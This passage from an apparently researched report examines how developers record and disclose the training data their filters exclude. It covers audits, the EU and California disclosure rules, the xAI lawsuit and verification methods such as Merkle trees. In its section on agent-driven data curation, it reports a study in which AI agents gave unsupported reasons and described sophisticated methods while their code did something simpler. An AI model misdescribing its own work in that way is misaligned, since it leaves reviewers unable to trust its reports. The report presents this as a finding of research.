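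| Decision | Who approved it, and when | Head of web data, October 12, 2026 |
| Scope | What the rule examined, and the unit it removes | 2 billion English pages left after removing exact copies; whole pages |
| Amount | Pages and tokens removed | 60 million pages (3%); 48 billion tokens (2.4%) |
| Overlap | How many pages no other rule would have removed | About 22 million (37% of a sample) |
| Sample | What the team kept, and for how long | 10,000 random removed pages, for five years |
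| False removals | The audit result, with its margin of error | 214 of 1,070 pages (20%, give or take 2.4 points), or about 12 million pages |
| Groups | Removal rates for acceptable pages | Mathematics 31%; everything else 0.2% |
| Effect on the model | Results of training with and without the removed pages | General benchmarks 0.2 points higher with the rule, margin 1.0; mathematics not measured |
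| Review | A date, and a finding that would change the rule | By February 1, 2027; exempt mathematics if the rule costs more than 1 point on a mathematics test |
| Challenges | Where to send one, and when to expect an answer | Web form; reply with reasons within 30 days |

The rule removes nearly a third of the acceptable mathematics pages. This loss is easy to miss because the rule removes only 3% of all pages, four out of five of its removals were correct, and the team never tested mathematics. If the corpus had about 24 million acceptable mathematics pages, the rule wrongly removed 7.4 million of them, about three-fifths of all its false removals. The teacher could cite those figures and ask for a review without knowing how the algebra page itself scored.

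The overlap field shows when loosening one rule would not be enough to restore a page. If two other rules would also have removed the algebra page, loosening this one won't bring it back.

Some fields cannot be fully public. Luccioni and colleagues accept that the risk of liability may limit what a dataset's makers can say, so a public record might give only the type of legal request. It might also have to omit exact thresholds, which spammers could exploit, and samples of what privacy or weapons filters removed. If the developer has no right to keep the text removed by a privacy filter, it should keep only counts.

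### Writing it when the team decides

The team should record the exclusion rule, the reason for it and its approval before the full run, along with estimates from a small trial, and add the final counts afterwards. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting documentation early because people forget the reasons for their choices. For example, Orr had to interview one of C4's creators to learn why they had borrowed Shutterstock's word list, which a sentence written at the time would have explained.

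A team that writes down its reason for an exclusion afterwards can also choose whichever reason best fits the results. If a filter meant to remove toxic text turns out to improve exam scores, the team may be tempted to describe it as a quality filter.

The record belongs in the same repository as the filter's code, so that each saved version of the code includes the matching record. If an engineer lowers the threshold from 70% to 60%, the new threshold and the new record go in together, and an automatic check can refuse to run a filter whose record is missing or out of date. The old record has to stay available too, because people will still be using models trained on the old corpus. (Whoever controls the repository could still rewrite its history, and preventing that takes separate measures.)

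### What developers record now

Developers of open corpora already publish much of this record. The Apertus team releases its filtering code, and the Olmo 3 report gives document counts for most steps. FineWeb's developers also published how much more text a milder punctuation rule would have kept and how much it would have lowered benchmark scores. Outsiders would struggle to reconstruct these rules, amounts and tested alternatives later.

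A small project can also keep part of such a record. *L20-Edu-135M* (Yin Li, 2026) describes training a model with 135 million parameters on a single graphics chip. In the second stage of training, the pipeline examined 9,653,444 candidate records and kept 2,961,947, so it rejected 69%. The report lists the main causes of rejection, including low quality scores, very short text, repeated lines and too few letters, but does not give a count for each. It does give counts for benchmark overlaps. The pipeline removed 23 examples, of which 11 matched one science test and six matched each of two others.

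Yin Li is also unusually clear about the limits of these numbers. No comparison model was trained without the filters, so the report does not credit any filter with improving the scores. If a training setting was missing from the saved logs, Yin Li left it out of the table, and it was "not reconstructed from memory". The table is more useful with a few gaps than it would be if guesses filled them.

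Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters, and does give counts. The team began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The table shows what then happened to the English and technical text, in trillions of tokens.

| Type of web text | At the start | After removing near-copies | After rules | After quality classifiers |
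|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Other science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Other English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 |

The team also tested filtering rules that it chose not to use, though many developers apply them early and with the same thresholds. These rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the text, or about 1.8 trillion tokens, from the technical web pages in Beam's final mix. Few published figures show so clearly how much text a conventional filter would remove.

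To find its own rules, the team had a model score thousands of pages of each type from 0 to 4. It then calculated each candidate rule's efficiency,

e = (q_kept − q_all) / r,

where q_all is the average score before filtering, q_kept is the average score of the text that survives, and r is the share of tokens removed. A rule that removes 40% of the tokens and raises the average from 1.5 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1.5, while removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The measure depends entirely on the model's idea of quality, but the team also inspected the pages that each leading candidate would remove and keep before choosing. That would be an ideal moment to write an exclusion record, since the rule, the amount, the alternatives and a sample are all at hand. The published table combines all the rules in a stage, however, so outsiders can't tell what any single rule removed.

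Reflection AI used safety filters to remove sexual material and sensitive personal data, but its account of these filters doesn't give the amount removed for either. Outsiders would particularly want these figures, given what audits found about C4's word list.

The team kept far more detailed records of its PDFs. It listed corrupt, encrypted and overlong documents in a table with the reason for rejecting each one, and recorded whether the software could read each page. These records let long jobs resume after a failure. Beam's training data also links each stretch of text to its source document, but only for text that survived filtering. A developer that can track rejected PDFs for engineering reasons could do much the same for web pages.

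### When an AI agent chooses the data

AI agents can now choose training data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pool of 665,000 examples for training a model to answer questions about images. Each agent had to pick 10,000, excluding about 98.5% of the pool. It then saw how a model trained on its selection performed on eight benchmarks, and revised the selection over ten rounds. The best agent averaged 33.7 points, compared with 31.9 for random selection and 33.3 for the better of two published methods.

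The researchers' system automatically saved each round's code, list of chosen examples, contamination check, scores and notes under one version number. Few human teams publish records this complete, but the agents' notes often gave poor reasons, such as "increase diversity", without linking the goal to any evidence. A language model that graded each round judged that only 57% of the best agent's choices were based on concrete evidence.

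The researchers then required the agent to write an observation, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change, and to cite evidence. The grounded share rose to 91%, but the average score fell to 32.9. Requiring the agent to adapt a published method instead brought the share to 100% and produced the best single result, 34.9. Requiring reasons therefore doesn't guarantee better data, but it gives a reviewer something to check.

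A reviewer also cannot rely on the agent's description of its own rule. Kang and colleagues found that optional guidance often changed an agent's vocabulary more than its code. The agent would name a sophisticated method and then implement something simple, such as a length limit. The rule in the record should therefore come from the code.

Agents can also try many rules quickly, which makes luck a bigger problem. Ten random selections in the study scored between 31.5 and 32.5, so someone who published only the best of them could report a gain of 0.6 points over the average by chance alone. A record of an agent's decision should name the model and include its instructions, the number of attempts, the discarded rules, and the results of a fresh training run to confirm the winning rule.

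Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove underrepresented examples, and recommend human or automated review of the agents' selections. A person should do the final review of a disputed rule, and that person's name should be recorded in the decision field. An agent can draft a reply to the teacher, but someone at the company has to be responsible for it.

### What it costs to keep

For a developer with a hundred rules, a log of all 245 billion of Beam's starting pages would take about 12 terabytes before compression. Each page's entry needs about 49 bytes: 16 to identify the address, 16 to identify the text, 13 for the yes-or-no verdicts of up to 100 rules, and 4 for a quality score. By comparison, Reflection AI saved a 14.5-terabyte snapshot of the model every two training steps during its largest reinforcement-learning run. Developers might also object to the work involved, which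 is harder to estimate than the storage.

Pipelines usually stop at the first rule a page fails, so running all hundred rules on every page would take more computation. The developer could log the first failure for every page and run the remaining rules only on a random sample.

Keeping all the removed text would take far more space. Beam's English and technical web text shrank by about 101 trillion tokens, or roughly 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. But more than half of that was near-copies, and an audit needs only a sample. Keeping ten thousand 5-kilobyte pages for each of 100 rules would take 5 gigabytes.

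Staff time is the larger expense. At 107 hours for each full audit of 1,070 pages, auditing all hundred rules would take more than 10,000 hours. A developer could instead fully audit the ten largest or most disputed rules, which would take about 1,070 hours. One person could then read 100 removed pages for each of the other ninety rules, which would take another 300 hours. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rule that is wrong 20% of the time from one that is wrong 60% of the time. If each record takes an hour to write, the total is about 1,470 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The same figures could go into any public summary that the law requires.

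That is feasible for a company like Reflection AI, which used 6,144 chips for nearly four weeks to pretrain Beam. A lone researcher couldn't spend that long, but could still log how many items each rule excluded and write "not measured" in the untested fields.

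## What the law requires developers to disclose

The record of the letter-ratio rule would show the schoolteacher that the rule removes nearly a third of good mathematics pages. Few companies would volunteer a figure like that, so it matters what the law makes them publish. The European Union and California both require public summaries of training data, but their laws mainly cover what went into a model. They help a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but are much less useful to a teacher who wants to know why a company left a page out.

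### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the standard form they fill in, with sections on the model, its data sources and how the data was processed.

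Disclosures about exclusions fall mostly under data processing. In Section 3.1, companies describe how they respect copyright opt-outs, including which signals their dataset suppliers honoured. In Section 3.2, they give a "general description" of their measures against illegal content, such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers. They don't have to disclose the listed words, the classifier thresholds or the amount of content removed. Section 3.2 also doesn't cover "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model".

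This exception covers a large share of what filters remove. In Reflection AI's pipeline, quality classifiers removed more than half of the ordinary English web text that reached them, and a company could complete Section 3.2 without mentioning removal on that scale. Lawful but offensive text also seems to fall outside the section. A word list like C4's belongs in the summary if a company uses it to catch illegal material, but probably not if the company uses it to keep offensive language out of its model's output.

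The form's closest question to one about quality filters is in its section on public datasets. A company that trained on part of a large dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". "We chose high-quality documents" might well be a sufficient answer. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the company's public data of that type, measured after filtering. If a filter removes most of a dataset's pages, the dataset can therefore fall below 3%, and the company then doesn't have to name it.

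The form also requires only a broad range for the total amount of data, measured after processing. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A company could filter out 99.9% of a 10-trillion-token corpus and still tick the same box.

### Why the list of domains proves little

Companies that crawl the web themselves must list the top 10% of the domains they used, ranked by how much text each supplied. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The teacher might not find the algebra site on such a list.

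Suppose that a company crawls a million domains and its filters remove everything from 200,000 of them. It trains on text from the other 800,000 and lists the largest 80,000. The unlisted domains then consist of 200,000 that it excluded and 720,000 that it used, so 78% of the missing domains are in the training data after all. (These numbers are invented, but small sites will usually be missing whether or not a filter removed them.)

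Finding a domain on the list doesn't prove that the company used a particular page from it, since the company may have used one page and dropped the rest. The list gives names only in the form "example.com", so a teacher whose pages are on a shared blogging platform would see only the platform's name. The company reports text from Common Crawl in the section on public datasets, which has no list of domains.

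The European Commission recommends that companies voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular unlisted domain. An answer would help the teacher establish that the page is missing, the first step towards a review, but it wouldn't show which rule removed it.

The form also does not require companies to disclose material that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from it. According to the notice, retrieved material may significantly influence answers, and companies may describe it voluntarily. The summary therefore need not show whether a publisher is missing from a retrieval index.

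### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can find out more than the public can. Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that model providers must keep and hand over on request. It includes how the provider selected and curated its data, for example by cleaning or filtering it, and how the provider checks for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Annex XII entitles companies that build products on the model to a shorter account, which also covers curation. Providers of open-source models are generally exempt from both annexes unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, a category for the most powerful models.

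A description of a quality filter therefore belongs in the confidential file but not in the public summary. According to the notice, the Commission kept "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential to balance transparency against trade secrets. But Annex XI has no specific entry for how much a filter removed or how often it was wrong. An official who wanted to know how many good mathematics pages a filter had removed would have to ask, and the company might never have measured it.

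Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can check whether a company filled in the summary correctly and ask for corrections. The maximum fine is

max(3% of worldwide annual turnover, €15 million),

so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The office will not check whether a company used particular works.

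Companies have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, if they explain why. Those gaps are likely to include filters that nobody documented at the time.

Some companies seem to have waited for the enforcement date. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated July 29, four days before enforcement began. OpenAI had published the model's safety documentation in April. The summary is due when a model goes on the EU market, so if GPT-5.5 went on that market in April, the summary was about three months late. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September and opens with the headings of the 2025 form. It applies its answers on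 data types and quantities to all later releases of that model.

### California's question about cleaning

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers systems released since 2022, and the summary must address 12 topics. The ninth comes closest to covering exclusions. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the summary must state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets "by the developer", and for what purpose.

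Earlier versions of the bill required more disclosure about data cleaning. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in April 2024 required "a description of any cleaning", and the same words appear in a June analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version the governor signed in September replaced "a description of" with "whether". A developer must still give a purpose, but could arguably comply by answering "yes, to improve quality".

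The words "by the developer" create another gap. If a company trains on a corpus that someone else has already filtered, the company didn't do that filtering itself. The dataset's maker may have removed the teacher's page years earlier with a symbol rule, and no one has to disclose the removal.

The first disclosures were brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public sources, partners, users, human trainers and AI-generated text as the sources of its data, which amounts to "trillions of tokens". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both described their data in general terms, with little detail on specific datasets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, found OpenAI's disclosure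 particularly general. Although xAI was suing to block the law, it also posted a summary, listing broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

These documents may set the standard for other developers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says many developers appear to have been waiting for the largest companies to go first and will probably follow their approach. The statute doesn't define "high-level summary" or set its own penalty. The state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law, so until it challenges a vague summary, other companies have little reason to write a better one.

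A right to ask about a particular work would help more than a broad summary. But OpenAI's copyright counsel told California lawmakers that they shouldn't make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*).

### Does disclosure take a company's trade secrets?

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. One of its claims rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The US Supreme Court has recognised since 1984 that a trade secret can be property. xAI says that its choice of datasets, and how it uses them, give it an advantage only while rivals don't know about them. According to PPC Land, its complaint argues that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that xAI was using, it would almost certainly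 acquire the same one.

xAI argues first that the law simply destroys its property. Its fallback argument is that the law burdens the property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. For the fallback argument, courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the rule and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the secret. The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI on the last point, because the company couldn't have planned for a duty that didn't yet exist.

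California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Hattingh (2026) similarly argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a company with a valuable new method for filtering data can say that it filters its data without giving away the method.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as accepting that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had described its own secrets too abstractly for him to find that it was likely to win. A more specific complaint could therefore do better, especially against a law that required developers to disclose exact thresholds or word lists.

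### Does the law force a company to state opinions?

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Much depends on how strictly the courts decide to review the law.

| Test | What California has to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, in the March ruling |
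| Relaxed (*Zauderer*) | The disclosures are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

California says that the summaries are factual product information, like an ingredient label, and help customers compare systems. Bernal mostly agreed, according to the extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A customer might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on medical data, for example. xAI argued that California was trying to influence what its models say, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague, at least on the early evidence. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win on free speech grounds,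 because the case might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers.

xAI's objection to explaining why it cleans its data matters most for exclusions. An opposing brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, says that xAI singles out two parts of the law: how datasets serve a system's intended purpose, and the purpose of any cleaning. xAI compares them to a California law that made social media companies explain how they moderated certain kinds of controversial content. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against that law because it forced companies to reveal their opinions about those topics.

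The brief answers that "there is no controversy around why developers clean data". That's true of removing duplicates or garbled text. But the developers of TildeOpen removed clusters of Russian documents with keywords on war or LGBT subjects, and other researchers have tested removing unflattering portrayals of AI. People could easily disagree about the reasons for either filter. The more a law requires developers to disclose about politically disputed exclusions, the more it resembles the law the court rejected.

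A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring developers to disclose only facts, namely the rule, the amount removed and the audit results. But a reviewer also needs the stated ground for a removal to decide whether it was a mistake. In the 2024 ruling, the court also said that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may count as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily. Requiring a company to publish grounds it has already written down might therefore be safer than requiring it to write an explanation for the state.

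The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is natural because the law leaves its list of topics open-ended. The court had not published a decision by November 28. It is deciding only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

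The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a ruling that applies strict scrutiny would endanger other disclosure laws, including California's and New York's laws on catastrophic AI risks. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably harm those laws less.

### Rules about what to remove

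China goes beyond disclosure and requires developers to exclude some data. TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, requires developers to test a sample from each source before collecting its data. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not use the source. They must test the data again after collection and filter it with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The forbidden material includes obscenity, violence, and content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. Two national standards that build on this approach took effect on November 1, 2025: GB/T 45652-2025 on training data and GB/T 45654-2025 on AI services.

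The 5% limit applies to whole sources. If 6% of a news site's articles are forbidden, a developer can't use the other 94% either. The 2024 document also requires people to check at least 4,000 items from the corpus, of which at least 96% must pass. This check detects only forbidden material that the filter missed. A developer who removes ten acceptable pages for every forbidden one would pass more easily than one who filters carefully, and would have no reason to tell the people who wrote those ten pages.

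The US government instead uses its buying power, through a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House budget office asks vendors for items such as a usage policy, a card describing the model, system or data, and a way for users to report bad answers.

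Removing one side's newspapers from a training corpus could tilt a model's answers, so the order could in principle cover such an exclusion. But the order targets intentional bias in answers and doesn't require developers to list the sources they removed. A vendor could supply a model card and a good evaluation without mentioning that the newspapers were removed.

None of these disclosure rules would be likely to reveal the most important figure in the letter-ratio record, the 31% of acceptable mathematics pages that the filter removes.

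| Rules | Who receives the information | What it would probably reveal about the letter-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | At most a general remark about selecting pages from public datasets |
| EU Annex XI | AI Office, on request | That the company filters out garbled text, and perhaps the exact rule |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | That the company cleaned its data, and a general purpose |
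| China's standards | Assessors and regulators | Little, because the rule isn't aimed at forbidden content |
| US procurement rules | The agency buying the model | Little, because the rule isn't ideological |

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the drop since 2024 may be because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% a year earlier to 30%.

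Three of the 100 indicators cover data processing. They assess whether a company discloses its methods, their purpose and how it carries them out. The total score is a poor measure of openness about exclusions, because a company could disclose nothing about its filters and still score 97. None of the three indicators covers errors, so a company could also describe every filter and earn all three points without disclosing how much good material it had removed.

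The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists data acquisition and data properties as areas where companies tend to score poorly. It doesn't list data processing, so companies might do somewhat better there, perhaps because describing a filter in general terms reveals less than naming the sources of the data. But the researchers found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't tell whether companies' removal of test questions worked.

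Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points for disclosing data, labour and computing as the rest. Business customers can refuse to buy until they get an answer, which the teacher can't do. The index came out in December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and the EU began enforcement, so it can serve as a baseline for judging whether either law changes what companies disclose.

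### Would more detail help?

Even a complete list of a model's training data might not help the teacher much. Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, then describe the process as orderly, so readers can't see where someone could have chosen differently. Orr adds that the big laboratories don't disclose how their crawlers find and prioritise pages, a stage at which some material is excluded before there is any dataset to describe. On this view, stricter rules about listing contents would produce longer documents without making anyone more accountable.

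The history of C4's word list supports Orr. Anyone could look up the forbidden words, but only an interview revealed why the team had chosen them. A critic who knows the reason can question the choice of list as well as the removal of particular pages.

Asking developers for reasons isn't enough. AB 2013 already requires them to state the purpose of any data cleaning, but a company can answer in a few words that would fit almost any filter. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, AI agents that chose training data gave reasons such as "increase diversity" without evidence. Numbers make a reason easier to check, as Dodge and colleagues showed in their audit of C4's blocklist.

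Companies object that detailed disclosure would expose their secrets. In its reply brief, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Details about filters can also help rivals. FineWeb's developers published the results of their filtering experiments, so a rival who reads them doesn't have to repeat the work. A company that sells access to its models has more to lose than they did by publishing such results.

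Hattingh answers the trade-secret claim by arguing that a company can disclose that a filter exists without revealing its method. This is a good defence of AB 2013 as written, because the law makes companies reveal so little. But knowing only that a filter exists is of almost no use to people who want to contest an exclusion.

Hattingh also suggests that disclosure to regulators could meet some of the public's need for information. Splitting disclosure between the public and regulators would suit exclusions fairly well. A company could publish the reason for each major filter, the amount it removed and the share of removals that were mistakes, and give the thresholds and word lists only to a regulator. A competitor couldn't build a better filter just from learning that this one wrongly removes 31% of good mathematics pages. The figure might embarrass the company, but that wouldn't make it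 a trade secret.

The objection that detailed rules are unworkable is strongest against rules that cover every page or every work. The European Commission decided that listing individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires, and it asks less of small companies. A rule on exclusions could similarly require large developers to publish audits of their largest or most disputed filters, while a lone researcher would report only the number of items that each filtering rule removed.

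## Checking that the record is true

A law could make a developer publish how much a filter removed, but the figure could still be wrong. Even a simple claim that material has been removed can be hard to check, as a dispute over Common Crawl shows. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl appeared to be misleading publishers. Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from the New York Times and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but its archives still held them.

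Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). Skrenta denied lying to anyone and said that nobody can edit the archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A search may then return "no captures", which Skrenta says doesn't show "what is stored internally".

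According to Common Crawl itself, the old articles can remain in files that anyone can download. Whether it misled the publishers depends on what it told each of them, but a publisher who relied on the search tool would have reached the wrong conclusion.

The dispute has grown since. In April 2026, a letter on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* adds that the letter also asked it to ban AI uses of the archive. In June, another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that this letter accused Common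 Crawl of confirming some removals and then saying, after long delays, that technical costs had prevented them. The group's lawyers are considering whether such statements were misrepresentations. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

Digital Applied's *Publishers vs Common Crawl* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says that more than two million Dutch articles were removed in November 2025, and that the Danish removal was only about half complete more than six months after the request. If those figures are right, either Common Crawl can delete old material after all, or "removed" again means hidden from search. A publisher can find out which by checking the archive files.

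### What outsiders can check

Few training corpora are open to that kind of check. Where a corpus is public, text search is the best tool. Dodge and colleagues put a searchable copy of C4 online, and *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing code, came with a public search index of the model's whole training dataset. The schoolteacher could search for a distinctive sentence from the algebra page to see whether the corpus contains it.

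Finding the sentence settles the matter, but not finding it is weaker evidence. The text-extraction software may have garbled the page, so the teacher should try several sentences and avoid the equations. The search also covers only the data the developer published, which might differ from the data used for training.

If the corpus is secret, an outsider can try to infer its contents from the model, which is called membership inference. The usual test measures how well the model predicts a document, on the theory that it will do better on text it was trained on. But a model may predict a page well because the page is full of common phrases, or badly because the page appeared only once among trillions of training tokens.

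The tests work poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used a method that needs much more computation, training many comparison models with and without particular documents (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). In realistic settings, their test still ranked a training document above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

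Such tests are especially bad at showing that a page was left out. Suppose that a test flags 10% of the pages a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the teacher starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance the page was used, and the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%.

A model that recites a long, unusual passage provides much better evidence, but only that the passage was included.

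### Why the finished model can't settle it

Access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, wouldn't solve the problem. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that different datasets can produce the same weights. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step adjusts the weights using the average over a batch of documents:

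new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch),

where the gradient is the change that a document calls for and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that one page calls for a change of 3 in some weight and another for a change of −1. Their average is 1. Two other pages that call for changes of 2 and 0 give the same average, so the new weight doesn't reveal which pair the developer used.

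Thudi and colleagues show that a developer could falsify even a training log, which lists the batches and saves copies of the model along the way, by replacing a batch with another that produces almost the same update to the model. The developer could then claim never to have used a publisher's article, without retraining anything. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and that proving this requires outside scrutiny.

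Forging a log is harder in practice than this suggests. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different results, so a verifier has to tolerate small errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors and found that existing forgeries produce much larger ones, often by several orders of magnitude. They also suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. A verifier can therefore detect known forgeries, but only by repeating the steps, which requires the log, the data and suitable hardware, not just the weights.

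### Committing to the data before training

If a developer publishes a cryptographic hash of its corpus before training, it will find it much harder to lie about the contents later. A hash is a checksum, commonly 32 bytes long, computed from a file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the developer can't later pass off another corpus as the original. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed using hashes in this way to stop a developer from claiming to have used other data.

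With one hash for the whole corpus, however, the teacher would need the whole corpus to check one page. A Merkle tree avoids this:

1. The developer hashes every document and sorts the hashes in numerical order.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes.
3. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left.
4. It publishes the root, with a date, somewhere it can't alter later.

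To prove that a page is in the corpus, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The teacher hashes the page, combines the result with the first neighbour, and continues upward. If the final result matches the published root, the page is in the tree.

Sorting also lets the developer prove that a page is absent. Suppose, with hashes shortened to three digits, that the algebra page hashes to 512. The developer shows that 498 and 530 are in the tree and next to each other. If 512 were in the tree, it would have to be between them, so the page isn't there.

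These proofs are small. A tree with 33 levels holds

2³³ = 8,589,934,592

documents, or about 8.6 billion. Proving that one of them is present takes 33 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,056 bytes. A proof of absence needs two such paths, about two kilobytes, which is less than most emails.

The proof of absence fails if the developer sorted the list wrongly, since the page could then be somewhere else in the tree. An auditor can check the order by reading all the hashes once. Alternatively, the developer can use a variant of the tree in which each document's hash determines its position. The developer must also publish the same root to everyone. Otherwise it could show a publisher one tree and a regulator another.

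The more useful tree for exclusions would cover everything the pipeline examined, including what it removed. If the developer put its log of every page's verdicts into such a tree, it could show the teacher the entry for the algebra page and prove that the verdict was in the log from the start, without revealing anyone else's entry. Even with the 245 billion pages Reflection AI started from, the tree would have 38 levels and the proof would take up about 1.2 kilobytes. An auditor with access to the whole log could also recount the removals and compare the total with the public record.

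A tree would also ease the conflict between deletion and integrity that Common Crawl describes. The archive's operator could delete an article and keep its 32-byte hash. The root would still match, everyone could still verify the remaining pages, and the gap would be visible. Converting an existing archive of many petabytes would be a big job, but a new crawl could use a tree from the start.

### Data Portraits

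A Merkle proof requires the developer's cooperation each time someone requests one. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes publishing a compact file that anyone can query without the developer's help. The paper's file for the Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes, takes up 27 gigabytes, or about 3% of the corpus's size. The full-text index and suffix array used for comparison are nearly twice the size of the data they cover.

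The file is a Bloom filter, which starts as a long row of zeros. To add a piece of text, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To look up a piece of text, it checks the same positions. If any of them is still 0, nobody added that text. If they are all 1, the text is probably there, but other entries may have set those positions by chance. The probability of such a false match is roughly

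p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k,

where m is the number of positions, n is the number of pieces added and k is the number of hash functions. Marone and Van Durme use about 14 positions per piece. With ten hash functions, p comes to about 0.0012, close to the rate of one in 1,000 that they report.

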